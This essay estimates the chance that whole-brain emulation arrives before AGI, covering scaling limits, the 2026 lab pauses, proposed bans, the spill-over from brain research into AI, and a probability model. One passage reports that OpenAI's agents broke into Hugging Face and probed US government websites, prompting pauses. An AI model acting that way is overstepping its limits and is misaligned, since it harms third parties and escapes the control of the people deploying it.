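AI companies have improved their models partly by spending more on computing. This approach would stall if another tenfold increase in spending improved them too little to justify the cost. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, written for the Carboncopies Foundation, Koene (2024) argues that this possibility is a reason to fund emulation.

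He started from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner measured progress in factors of ten of "effective compute", which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms. He expected about ten such factors in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, had delivered at most 1.5 per decade. Much of the growth he expected can happen only once. Companies can go from million-dollar training runs to clusters costing $100 billion or $1 trillion, but after that their budgets can grow only about as fast as the economy. The gains from switching to chips designed for AI will end when there are no general-purpose chips left to replace, and hiring will slow once companies employ most of the talented people who might work on algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected a "slow slog" if all this doesn't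 produce AGI by the early 2030s.

Koene took up the case in which it doesn't. His argument has four steps:

1. If clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion do not yield AGI, building larger ones would cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work.
2. Further progress would then depend on new insights about systems and algorithms.
3. Those insights "may very well have to come from the human brain", and in particular from how its regions combine different algorithms. Studying one region at a time would miss this, which is why he wants whole brains emulated from detailed scans.
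4. The outcome will be clear within a few years, so anyone who wants to hedge should invest in emulation now.

Spending has risen much as the argument assumes. Tom's Hardware reports that, as of their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate they would spend about $4 trillion in 2029, roughly an eighth of the American economy. So spending growth has to slow before the end of the decade, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

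But $725 billion is a year's spending by four companies on many sites. The largest operational AI data centre on Epoch's September 2026 list was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs tens of billions of dollars, so no single cluster had clearly reached even the lower end of Koene's range. Nobody has yet been able to test the condition on which his first step depends. Results since he wrote have also been strong, with METR's time horizon rising from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in spring 2026.

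If scaling failed at a trillion dollars, algorithms would still improve, reducing the need for spending. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, a cluster would match one 59,000 times larger running the original algorithms. The rate would surely drop, since researchers test new algorithms on large computers and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. But for the failure of scaling to delay AGI by 16 years or more, progress in algorithms would have to nearly stop as well.

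Koene offers the least support for his third step, although it needs the most. AI researchers have found important ideas without scanning brains. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation, and by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The next such idea might come from the brain, but engineers would probably use it in brain-inspired AI long before anyone had a human emulation. Koene gives investors a reason to fund brain research as a hedge against the failure of scaling, but little reason to think that emulation would arrive before AGI.

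Emulation research would still do fairly well in this kind of stall. Its small budget comes mostly from sources that don't depend on AI profits, although some donors made their money in technology and would have less to give. Chips would also get cheaper. The central estimate for a human emulation is 20,000 H100s, which would cost about $625 million at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. After a collapse in AI investment, companies might sell these chips for a fraction of that.

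### If an essential insight is missing

AGI research could also stall if nobody knows how to build some necessary ability, such as learning continuously from experience, and more computing power doesn't help. Emulation would then be the natural fallback, and investors would have a new reason to fund it.

An idea that ends the stall could turn up at any time. If researchers have the same chance of finding it each year, that chance can be at most about 4% for the stall to have even odds of lasting 16 years. For even odds of lasting 41 years, the gap between Metaculus's two dates, it can be at most 1.7%. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. With that many people looking, and AI systems helping them, 1.7% a year seems low. It is possible, since some scientific problems have gone unsolved for longer than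 41 years despite the efforts of many able people, but an argument that relies on such a stall needs to explain why this problem would be one of them.

### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies stopped or delayed parts of their work in 2026, and both called for the industry to slow down. These episodes are the best available evidence on whether politics or caution could stall AGI research.

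| Who and when | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned training run also stayed on hold | Two weeks for the reinforcement learning; the large run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, from late September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No published end date |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

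OpenAI's summer pause followed a cyberattack in which its own AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, and said it expected to have to pause again. By 30 November, OpenAI was describing this pause in the past tense, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

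Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company delayed training its next generation of models because it wanted higher security and alignment standards first. The delay did not follow an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that smaller experiments continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and that the company might extend the delay in January if it was unhappy with its progress. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training each new model and using it to research the next one's capabilities.

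The pauses with known lengths lasted weeks, while the shortest stall in the fast-forecast column is 16 years. The pauses do show that a company will give up time in a close race after its own systems alarm it, so a worse accident might bring a longer halt. But nothing in 2026 came close to stopping the field.

Neither company wants AGI research to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower gains in capability but added that "progress will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In a critical commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if careful operations and moderate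 caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If evidence suggested they could not, Amodei's own reasoning would favour a much longer halt.

Amodei's proposed legislation could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If AGI is six years away and companies produce a new generation every six months, twelve waits of 90 days would delay it by about three years, from 2032 to 2035. The plan would also let regulators block models that lacked adequate safeguards, which could delay it further. Even so, such rules would delay AGI by only a few years unless regulators kept refusing permission.

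### Bans, and whether they would cover emulations

A moratorium lasting decades would need the cooperation of more than one government. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

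American politics shows little sign of even the first step. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it was still in committee when Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) covered it. President Trump told the United Nations that week that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

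Whether such a ban would also stop emulation depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines it to include AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains. An emulation of a competent adult would match that performance as soon as it ran. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the Common Dreams report on the launch, quotes a definition that covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. An emulation running at ordinary human speed wouldn't meet that definition, but one running at five times that speed might. The summary does not mention brain emulation, so a court would first have to decide whether an emulation is artificial intelligence.

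Treaty proposals mostly use a different trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review, found that they regulate systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a ban on systems above 10²⁴ operations. Their draft also prohibits "human-level artificial intelligence" however it is built, and that clause could easily cover an emulation.

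Scher and colleagues would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would require monitoring and approval for those above 10²². An emulation that can learn changes its own synapses as it runs, and a strict inspector could call that training, although nobody trains an emulation in the usual sense. At the estimated 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, the emulation would pass the lower threshold within ten hours and the higher one in 12 to 39 days.

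Their draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Work on fly and fish emulations could therefore continue much as it does now. A mouse emulation would be at the limit, since it would need about 16 H100s if the human estimate is scaled down by number of neurons. A human emulation would have to run in a monitored facility. Tools for tracing neurons would probably still be allowed, because the draft makes exceptions for narrow applications of AI.

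A ban that limited only computation would weaken as algorithms improved. At the current threefold improvement a year, a training run at the limit would accomplish after five years what takes 243 times as much computation today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms too, and they would let the restrictions expand to other approaches that "seem likely to lead to ASI". So a moratorium may do little to put emulation ahead. A weak ban would probably fail before an emulation was ready. Governments that sustained a ban for decades would be determined to prevent superintelligence by any route, and would have little reason to ignore a rapidly approaching human emulation. Emulation would gain most from a lasting ban that deliberately exempted it, perhaps because regulators thought copied people safer than AGI.

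OpenAI's latest proposal would treat emulation quite differently. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. It suggested basing these limits partly on perplexity, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. People are poor at guessing the next word of a document, so an emulated physicist would score badly and stay within the limit. OpenAI would also let the limits rise as human capabilities grow, so if the law counted emulations as people, their arrival might raise the limits for AI.

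### If a shock hits computing and science in general

A long economic depression, or a war that closed Taiwan's chip factories, could unintentionally stall AGI research. Either would also slow emulation research, though not always as quickly. AGI developers want enormous numbers of the newest chips, whereas a first human emulation could run on 20,000 existing ones. If only chip production collapsed, microscopy and neuroscience could continue for some years. Emulation would then catch up with AGI a little, but the existing chips would wear out well before 2048.

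A law could cause a milder shock of the same type. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) proposed halting construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. This would hurt AGI developers much more than emulation researchers, because an emulation running on 20,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, or 1.5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and could easily fit in existing buildings.

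A depression or a major war would slow emulation as well as AGI. Mapping brains depends on public science budgets and donations, both of which would shrink, and teams that broke up would take years to rebuild. If the shock delayed AGI from 2032 to 2042 and emulation from 2064 to 2074, emulation would still be 32 years behind.

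## Checking how progress on one route speeds the other

Brain research and AI can each speed up the other. Brain research could help AI enough to end a stall in AGI research before any emulation is ready. AI tools could also speed up brain research enough for emulation to arrive well ahead of the forecasts, even if AGI research makes no progress.

### Why brain-inspired AI might come first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a push towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a copy of a person. An emulation has to reproduce every important part of the brain, whereas an engineer building AI needs only the useful parts and can write ordinary software to replace the rest.

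Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks that anyone who can make an emulation work must already understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build AI from them. A wiring map leaves out much, including gene activity, glia and chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. Nobody can measure and simulate all of it, so modellers have to decide which details matter to the brain's computation. Byrnes doubts that they can do this without knowing what the computation is. Once they know, they can program it directly. Copying a particular person still requires getting that person's memories into the program and connecting it to a suitable body.

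In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong and the EA Forum, he compares the problem to copying a computer chip. He says that the fastest modern computer can't simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time, but a programmer who knows the rules can easily write a version that runs on almost anything. This is a good argument against copying a brain molecule by molecule. It is weaker against copying one neuron by neuron, since about 20,000 H100s might be enough.

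Sandberg and Koene describe how to copy a brain without learning its algorithms, by measuring its low-level parts and working out each one's local rules. A team could fit a model to every type of neuron without discovering how billions of neurons together learn physics. Language models give some support to this view. Engineers can read every number inside them, as one commenter on the essay noted, and still have no general theory of how they think.

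I find the reply more convincing for forward dynamics than for the update rules.

Physiologists have published equations for forward dynamics for decades, but these have given AI developers little they could use. The update rules, however, could be what a stalled AGI field lacks. Engineers might not need to understand the rules to copy them into a large artificial network and train it.

Supporters of emulation expect it to contribute something to AI. Koene assumes that whole brains will yield insights for AI when he argues for funding emulation as a hedge. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions so that people can "deploy them elsewhere".

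### The argument from partial brain emulations

The 2026 essay calls such intermediate results partial brain emulations. The term covers any model that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, along with the methods and knowledge for building one. A very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, since a partial emulation need not talk or think.

The lists that make up the essay's argument come down to five claims:

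1. An emulation has many components, and researchers can get some of them right without the others.
2. They will make progress gradually, because some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others.
3. They will be able to reproduce useful abilities before they can reproduce everything that makes someone a recognisable and decent person.
4. AI developers will use whatever helps them, and an emulation project could not realistically keep its results secret.
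5. Emulation research will therefore strengthen AI before it produces a person.

The essay opposes emulation research on the grounds that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad.

The claim that progress will be gradual is the easiest of these to accept, since work on worms, flies and fish has been gradual so far. A team could avoid partial emulations only by jumping straight to a complete copy, for example with a machine that scanned every atom in a brain. The essay says this is coherent but would fail in practice, and admits that it gives little argument for the second point.

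The claim that an emulation would become capable before it had human drives and feelings rests on how the brain is organised and what researchers can test. The cortex, which does much of the learning and reasoning, has a fairly uniform structure, and researchers can test whether a simulated cortex solves problems. Human drives and social feelings depend heavily on the hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes describes as a tangle of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. It's also harder to test whether an emulation feels compassion at the right moments. A team could plausibly simulate a working cortex long before it could emulate a whole person.

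The essay's author argues that animal emulations would not avoid the problem. When a commenter objected that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence, however long it ran, the author replied that somebody else might make it dangerous, for example by enlarging the simulated cortex many times over and training the result. A mouse's cortex resembles a human's in its basic layout, but researchers have not shown that a bigger one would reason better or outperform existing AI systems.

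Another objection is that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies keep improving their systems without any help from emulation. The author replies that the case for emulation assumes an emulated person could do something that existing AI cannot. If so, researchers would have put at least part of that ability into a computer before they finished emulating the person.

The argument that brain research would speed up AGI is strongest when AGI has stalled for lack of an insight, which is also when emulation looks most attractive. If brain research doubled the yearly chance of finding the insight from 4% to 8%, the chance of the stall lasting 16 years would fall from about 50% to about 25%. A programme large enough to produce a human emulation in that time would do an enormous amount of research on learning, so it would be surprising if it didn't help find the insight.

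### What happens when machine learning fills the gaps

Emulation researchers will not be able to measure everything they need. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour, then using that relationship to infer what the neurons in larger brains do. According to the essay, machine learning will probably do much of this work, which would make the emulation less human.

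Suppose modellers know how a person's neurons pass signals but not how they learn. They could train an artificial component to do the learning. The resulting system might behave like the person for 30 seconds, then behave less and less like them as it learned in a way no human does. More training would probably make it more capable without making it more human, because it's much easier to measure whether a system solves problems than whether it solves them as a particular person would. The usual reason for trusting an emulation is that it has a human's values because it works like a human. Each part that modellers replaced in this way would weaken that reason.

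How much it weakens depends on what they train the component to do. If they train it to match recordings of real cells, it is still a model of biology, even where it is wrong. If they train it to succeed at a task, it can use any method that works, whether or not a real brain uses it. Brunton's team, for example, got a worm's connectome to walk on a fly's legs. The essay cites two fly-brain models from 2024 whose makers fitted some parameters to behaviour or task performance. Data on real cells are scarcest for the update rules, which matter most for learning, so modellers will be most tempted to train those rules for task success.

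A heavily trained hybrid would also affect which route counts as having come first. If the trained parts did most of the thinking, the system would be an AGI with some brain-derived components, so AGI would have come before emulation.

### Brain maps and the order of discoveries

Byrnes agrees with the essay that a project able to produce a true human emulation would have produced dangerous capabilities some time before. But he strongly supports connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, because he thinks it would reveal little about how the cortex learns. A connectome records the connections present at one moment, which are only indirect evidence of the learning process that produced them. Tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex are already public, as is MICrONS, a detailed map of a small piece of it. Byrnes expects a complete map to add little for anyone trying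 to copy the cortex's learning algorithm.

He expects it to add much more to knowledge of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Specialist laboratories carefully characterise about ten of the neuron groups in these regions a year, he says, so 3,000 would take three centuries. A connectome would show which groups to study first. Knowing how these circuits produce compassion might then help engineers build AI that has something like it.

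The essay leaves open whether mapping alone would help AI developers, and points out that mapping alone would not produce an emulation either. This narrows the disagreement considerably. Both sides worry most about research into how neurons learn, which emulation requires.

Eth's division of the field suggests how emulation might keep up with brain-inspired AI. Emulation depends more on measurement and computing power than on theory, so better microscopes and cheaper chips should favour it, although cheaper chips also help AGI research. Byrnes describes a case in which researchers have stored complete human connectomes before anyone understands the brain's algorithms. Once someone does, emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-inspired AI. With strict secrecy and some luck, the discoverers might even have a few years in which only emulations exist.

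### How much $100 million would bring AGI forward

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts a number on the spill-over and finds it negligible. The memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. The calculation is short:

Acceleration in years = F₁ × F₂

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. F₂ is $100 million divided by annual spending on relevant neuroscience.

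| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁, neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| F₂, $100 million as a share of annual spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| F₁ × F₂ | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The number of years until AGI drops out. A longer wait makes $100 million a smaller share of total neuroscience spending, but it also leaves more AI progress to speed up, and these effects cancel. (The memo nevertheless labels its results "per year of AI timeline", which looks like a slip.)

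The memo variously puts annual spending on the relevant neuroscience at $0.5 billion, $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion. The inconsistency makes little difference, because with F₁ at 3%, these figures give answers between about a quarter of a day and two days.

F₁ needs more scrutiny. The memo lists 20 major innovations in deep learning and rates how much each owed to neuroscience. Only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images, are rated "strong". Five are rated "weak", and the other 13, including the transformer, are rated "none". From these ratings, the author puts neuroscience's contribution at a generous 20% over the whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The author's average estimate is 3%, but the single most likely value is zero.

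Other evidence supports a low figure for the past. According to the memo, Gershman argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". The article also suggests that biological strategies could still make artificial networks more efficient and effective.

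We can't tell from history whether the future will be similar. The essay's author agrees that few ideas have passed from brains to AI, but thinks this is because neuroscience has not advanced far enough to offer many. On that view, the flow would increase sharply as emulation came closer, so we could learn little about it from the past 15 years.

To allow for a sudden discovery, the memo supposes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience finds a missing insight that advances AI by five years. That averages one year per decade, which gives the 10% in the high column, but the actual outcomes would be uneven. If AGI is ten years away and the relevant neuroscience receives $1.5 billion a year, an extra $100 million is about 0.7% of the ten-year total. It would have roughly a 0.13% chance of causing the five-year jump, and otherwise no effect. The memo also assumes that money spent on emulation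 is no more likely to produce the insight, per dollar, than other neuroscience funding, which the essay disputes.

The estimate also covers only a small addition to research spending, far less than a human emulation would cost. Scaling it up to Schons's $30 billion gives an acceleration of seven or eight months with the central numbers and three years with the high ones. So the memo and the essay can both be right, since one $100 million grant could hardly matter even if a full programme would speed up AI noticeably. Three years could decide which route finishes first if the two were close, but not if emulation is decades behind.

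### Flourish, a company that studies brains to build AI

Another argument in the memo is based on how AI companies spend their money. They spend $100–200 billion a year on research and development, compared with $2–4 billion a year for neuroscience concerned with computation. If brain research were a much better source of AI progress than its small share of spending suggests, the companies would be making an enormous mistake by not moving tens of billions into it.

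Some investors have started to fund brain research. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* reports that a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists says it wants to collect brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". Flourish therefore wants to find out how the brain learns, and would have little use for a copy of a particular person.

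Flourish's $500 million in funding equals about 17 years of spending on emulation at $30 million a year, but it is less than 1% of what AI companies spend annually on research and development, so it only slightly weakens the memo's argument. Under the memo's central formula, $500 million would bring AGI forward by about four days. That estimate is probably too low for Flourish, because it can choose its experiments for their value to AI, whereas most neuroscientists choose theirs for other reasons.

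Flourish shows where brain research might go if AGI stalled. Investors looking for a missing insight could pay for better microscopes, larger brain maps and experiments on learning, all of which emulation also needs. Once they had the algorithm, they would have little commercial reason to pay for scanning a person. If Flourish or a similar group succeeds first, a later emulation project would have fewer dangerous discoveries left to reveal, according to the essay. But by then, brain-inspired AI would probably be well ahead of emulation.

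### How AI tools speed up emulation

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, which announces Zanichelli and colleagues' report, divides emulation into recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring and building a digital model. AI can help with all three, but with some much more than others.

AGI would help brain emulation most in mapping the brain's wiring. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting software tracing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours at that rate, or about 150 million working years. AGI could make this correction work almost free, but the images would still have to be stored. Even after hundredfold compression, they would fill about 10 exabytes. Renting that much cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion a year,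 though buying the hardware might cost only $100–500 million.

In the experiments on update rules, AI could reduce the number of measurements researchers need by choosing the most informative ones. Molecular simulation leaves more room for improvement, because a capable AI could reduce the number of simulations and invent faster ways to run them.

In a passage the memo quotes, Schons doubts that these gains will multiply across the project. Emulation has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. If a 20-year project contains 15 years of analysis and five years of laboratory work that has to happen in sequence, instant analysis would still leave the five years of laboratory work.

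### Why emulation would take at least about a year after AGI

The memo asks how quickly a human emulation could follow if AI removed every obstacle that isn't physical. Its answer is at least about a year, because three stages have to happen largely one after another:

| Stage | Estimated time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Find and check the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches |
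| Scan, emulate and test a mouse brain | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

Together these take 7 to 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic case, slightly less than the sum of its own minimum times, and more than 12 months as more realistic. Its summary suggests several years. A cautious team might also test the method on monkeys before killing a human volunteer for a scan.

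The timetable is tight even with unlimited intelligence. Finishing 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, but manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. The memo assumes that factories could build the rest during the earlier stages, as part of a roughly $10 billion investment in equipment. Testing for slow changes in personality could take even longer, since an emulation running at five times human speed would need a year to go through five years of development.

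The memo's author is sceptical that a superintelligence could find a much faster method, because any scan has to extract petabytes of information about one individual from a large volume of tissue, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. This doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no such method exists, and the estimate is best read as a minimum for methods like today's.

The memo also starts its timeline at a more advanced stage than "AGI" suggests, since it assumes superintelligent AI has removed the non-physical obstacles. An emulation that arrives a year after such AI can't be the first superintelligence. If AI stays near human level, researchers would still have many non-physical problems to solve, and emulation would probably take longer than a year.

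Emulation can benefit from AI while AGI research is stalled only if AI can do much of the emulation work without being general. This could happen, because tracing neurons is a narrow task. If AGI research stalled just short of human level, emulation researchers would have far better tools than if it had stalled in 2014, when Sandberg built his model, and his dates could then prove decades too late. However, AGI researchers could use the same tools to search each new brain map and learning experiment for the idea they were missing.

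## Calculating the chance that emulation comes first

Nobody knows how hard AGI will turn out to be, so an estimate of the chance that emulation comes first has to cover several cases, from AGI within a few years to AGI after a long stall. For each case, multiply its probability by the chance that a human emulation would then arrive before both AGI and brain-inspired AI. Then add the results:

P(emulation first) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

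Here wᵢ is the probability of case i, and the w's add up to 1. The chance that emulation wins in that case, pᵢ, is easier to estimate in two parts:

pᵢ = eᵢ × (1 − b)

The first part, eᵢ, is the chance that an emulation is ready by the date when AGI would arrive without any help from emulation research. The second part accounts for that help using b, the chance that somebody uses brain research to build a human-level AI before the emulation is finished, given that the emulation would otherwise have come first. Such brain-inspired AI is a form of AGI, but it needs its own term because its arrival date depends on progress in emulation research.

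The result is only the chance that an emulation will be the first human-level machine intelligence, which is the weakest of the three claims about emulation as the "main route".

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI has an 85% chance of arriving before 2040 and a 5% chance of arriving in each of 2053, 2064 and 2080. The three later dates are used because they are the quartiles of Sandberg's model. Once his failed runs are counted, the model gives emulation a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of being ready by those dates, and just under 2% by 2040.

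| When AGI would arrive | Weight | Chance that an emulation is ready by then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 0.85 | At most 2% | At most 1.7% |
| 2053 | 0.05 | 20% | 1% |
| 2064 | 0.05 | 40% | 2% |
| 2080 | 0.05 | 60% | 3% |
| Total | 1.00 | | About 8% |

The figure in the first row is an upper bound, because an emulation would have to arrive before 2040 and also come before an AGI built in the same period. If AGI arrives in 2032, emulation has practically no chance of coming first. Leaving the row out lowers the total to 6%.

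Suppose it becomes clear that AGI will not arrive before 2040. The first row drops out, and the other three have a combined weight of 0.15. Those three rows contribute 6 percentage points to the overall chance that emulation comes first, so dividing 0.06 by 0.15 gives a revised chance of 40%.

Both figures assume that b is zero. If there is a 50% chance that brain-inspired AI intervenes, they fall to about 4% and 20%.

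Emulation could also arrive first but by too little time to matter. Interpolating between Sandberg's dates gives a chance of just under 4% that emulation arrives at least ten years before AGI, or 2% after allowing for brain-inspired AI. So in about half the cases where emulation arrives first, it leads by less than a decade.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies the chance of a stall and the chance that brain-inspired AI intervenes. It always splits the chance of a stall equally among 2053, 2064 and 2080.

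| Chance that AGI does not arrive before 2040 | b = 0 | b = 50% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 13.4% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 21% | 10.5% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The chance that brain-inspired AI intervenes has the largest effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% divides every estimate by five, so that even a 50% chance of a stall gives an estimate of about 2%. The length of the stall matters less. With b at zero and a 15% chance of a stall, the total is 4.7% if the stall always ends in 2053 and 10.7% if it always lasts until 2080.

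Changing the emulation forecast can have a misleadingly small effect on the total. In the older-data version of Sandberg's model, half the runs failed, but 10% of the successful ones produced an emulation before 2040. Interpolating between that version's quartiles gives chances of roughly 18%, 29% and 40% for the three late cases. The total is about 8.5%, which is close to the original answer, but nearly half of it now comes from emulation before 2040. That portion deserves very little weight, since even Schons's optimistic date is in the late 2040s.

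We can estimate b only from analogies and arguments, because there is no data from which to calculate it. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares the problem to asking in 1900 whether the first flying machines would flap their wings like birds. Understanding how birds fly could help an engineer design a fixed-wing aeroplane, which is much simpler than a bird, and anyone with a mostly working mechanical bird could have adapted it into a fixed-wing aeroplane. In the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Grace said she couldn't think of anything else that people had tried to copy from an animal by careful replication instead of by understanding it, which she called "perhaps telling".

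In the same discussion, Christiano described an exception, in which imaging and computing might become good enough to run an emulation while neuroscientists still understood the brain very badly. Then b would be low, because AI developers would have few principles to borrow. The fly model is some evidence that this could happen, since it predicted feeding and grooming from wiring and crude model neurons. But an emulation also has to learn, and research on how neurons learn is what AI developers would most want if their field had stalled. So 50% looks more like a low estimate of b than a high one.

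### What to infer from a stall

The worked example simplifies by using the same emulation dates whatever the reason for the stall. Each eᵢ should be the chance of an emulation *given* that AGI is that hard, and the reason AGI is hard may also affect emulation. A commenter raised this kind of problem with *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a forecast that multiplies the probabilities of many steps. For example, falling costs of running AI and a huge expansion in chip production would tend to happen together, so multiplying independent estimates of each would give too low a result. The forecasters replied that their estimates were already conditional. They put the chance of sufficient chip production at 46% given the earlier steps, and would have put it much lower on its own.

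Suppose AGI research stalls because intelligence depends on fine biological detail, such as chemistry inside neurons that artificial networks lack. An emulation would then have to include that detail, which would require more computing power, more molecular labels in the scan and many more experiments on how neurons change. Sandberg's results show part of this pattern. The early emulations in them include both crude and detailed models, but the later ones are more often computationally demanding. A stall for this reason should lower the estimate for emulation as well.

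A stall could instead happen because a good design for a mind is difficult to discover. Emulation would then keep its advantage, because it copies the design the brain already has. In *Why age of em will happen*, Hanson says he thinks evolution made the brain's software a marvel of integration and abstraction. Programmers build software from separate modules, which makes it smaller and quicker to write, but it also "rots" faster, becoming harder to adapt as it ages. He thinks matching the brain at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. Emulations would get the brain's software without anyone designing it, and would run on the same fast hardware as other programs.

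If the two explanations are equally likely, and needing fine detail halves the chance of emulation, the 40% for a stall falls to 30%:

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

A 50% chance of brain-inspired AI would halve the chance that emulation comes first, from 30% to 15%. The size of this reduction is a guess, but some reduction is hard to avoid unless one is sure that design is the obstacle.

Reaching 2053 without AGI would also suggest that researchers did not understand neurons well enough to emulate a person, because otherwise somebody would probably have used that knowledge to build AI. Eth gives a possible reason in his comments on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. Evolution did not design neurons to have tidy inputs and outputs, so they probably affect each other through many "side channels" that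 modellers would struggle to find.

Eth's estimate also illustrates how to convert between the two kinds of probability. He gave about a 1% chance that emulation comes first and arrives by 2053, and roughly a 60% chance that AGI arrives by then. That leaves a 40% chance of no AGI by 2053, so the chance of emulation if AGI hasn't arrived is about 1% ÷ 40%, or 2.5%. Sandberg's figure for the same date is 20%. The market itself stood at 38%, but it had only seven traders, and their estimate is higher than Sandberg's model supports even if we exclude the runs that fail.

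### Common mistakes

- Comparing only the medians. In the worked example, AGI's median falls before 2040 and emulation's around 2070, which makes it look as if emulation can't win. More than three-quarters of its 8% comes from the less likely cases in which AGI is decades late.
- Dropping "if it ever arrives". Sandberg's 2064 median covers only the runs that succeed. Using 25%, 50% and 75% in the example, without the correction for failed runs, raises the chance given a stall from 40% to 50%. With his older data, the same mistake would roughly double every estimate.
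- Ignoring brain-inspired AI. Leaving b out of the formula sets it to zero, which assumes that decades of brain research would not help anyone to build AGI before the emulation was ready.
- Treating a conditional probability as a forecast. "Emulation has a 40% chance of coming first if AGI stalls" and "emulation has an 8% chance of coming first" are both correct in the example. Quoting the first without its condition makes emulation look five times as likely.

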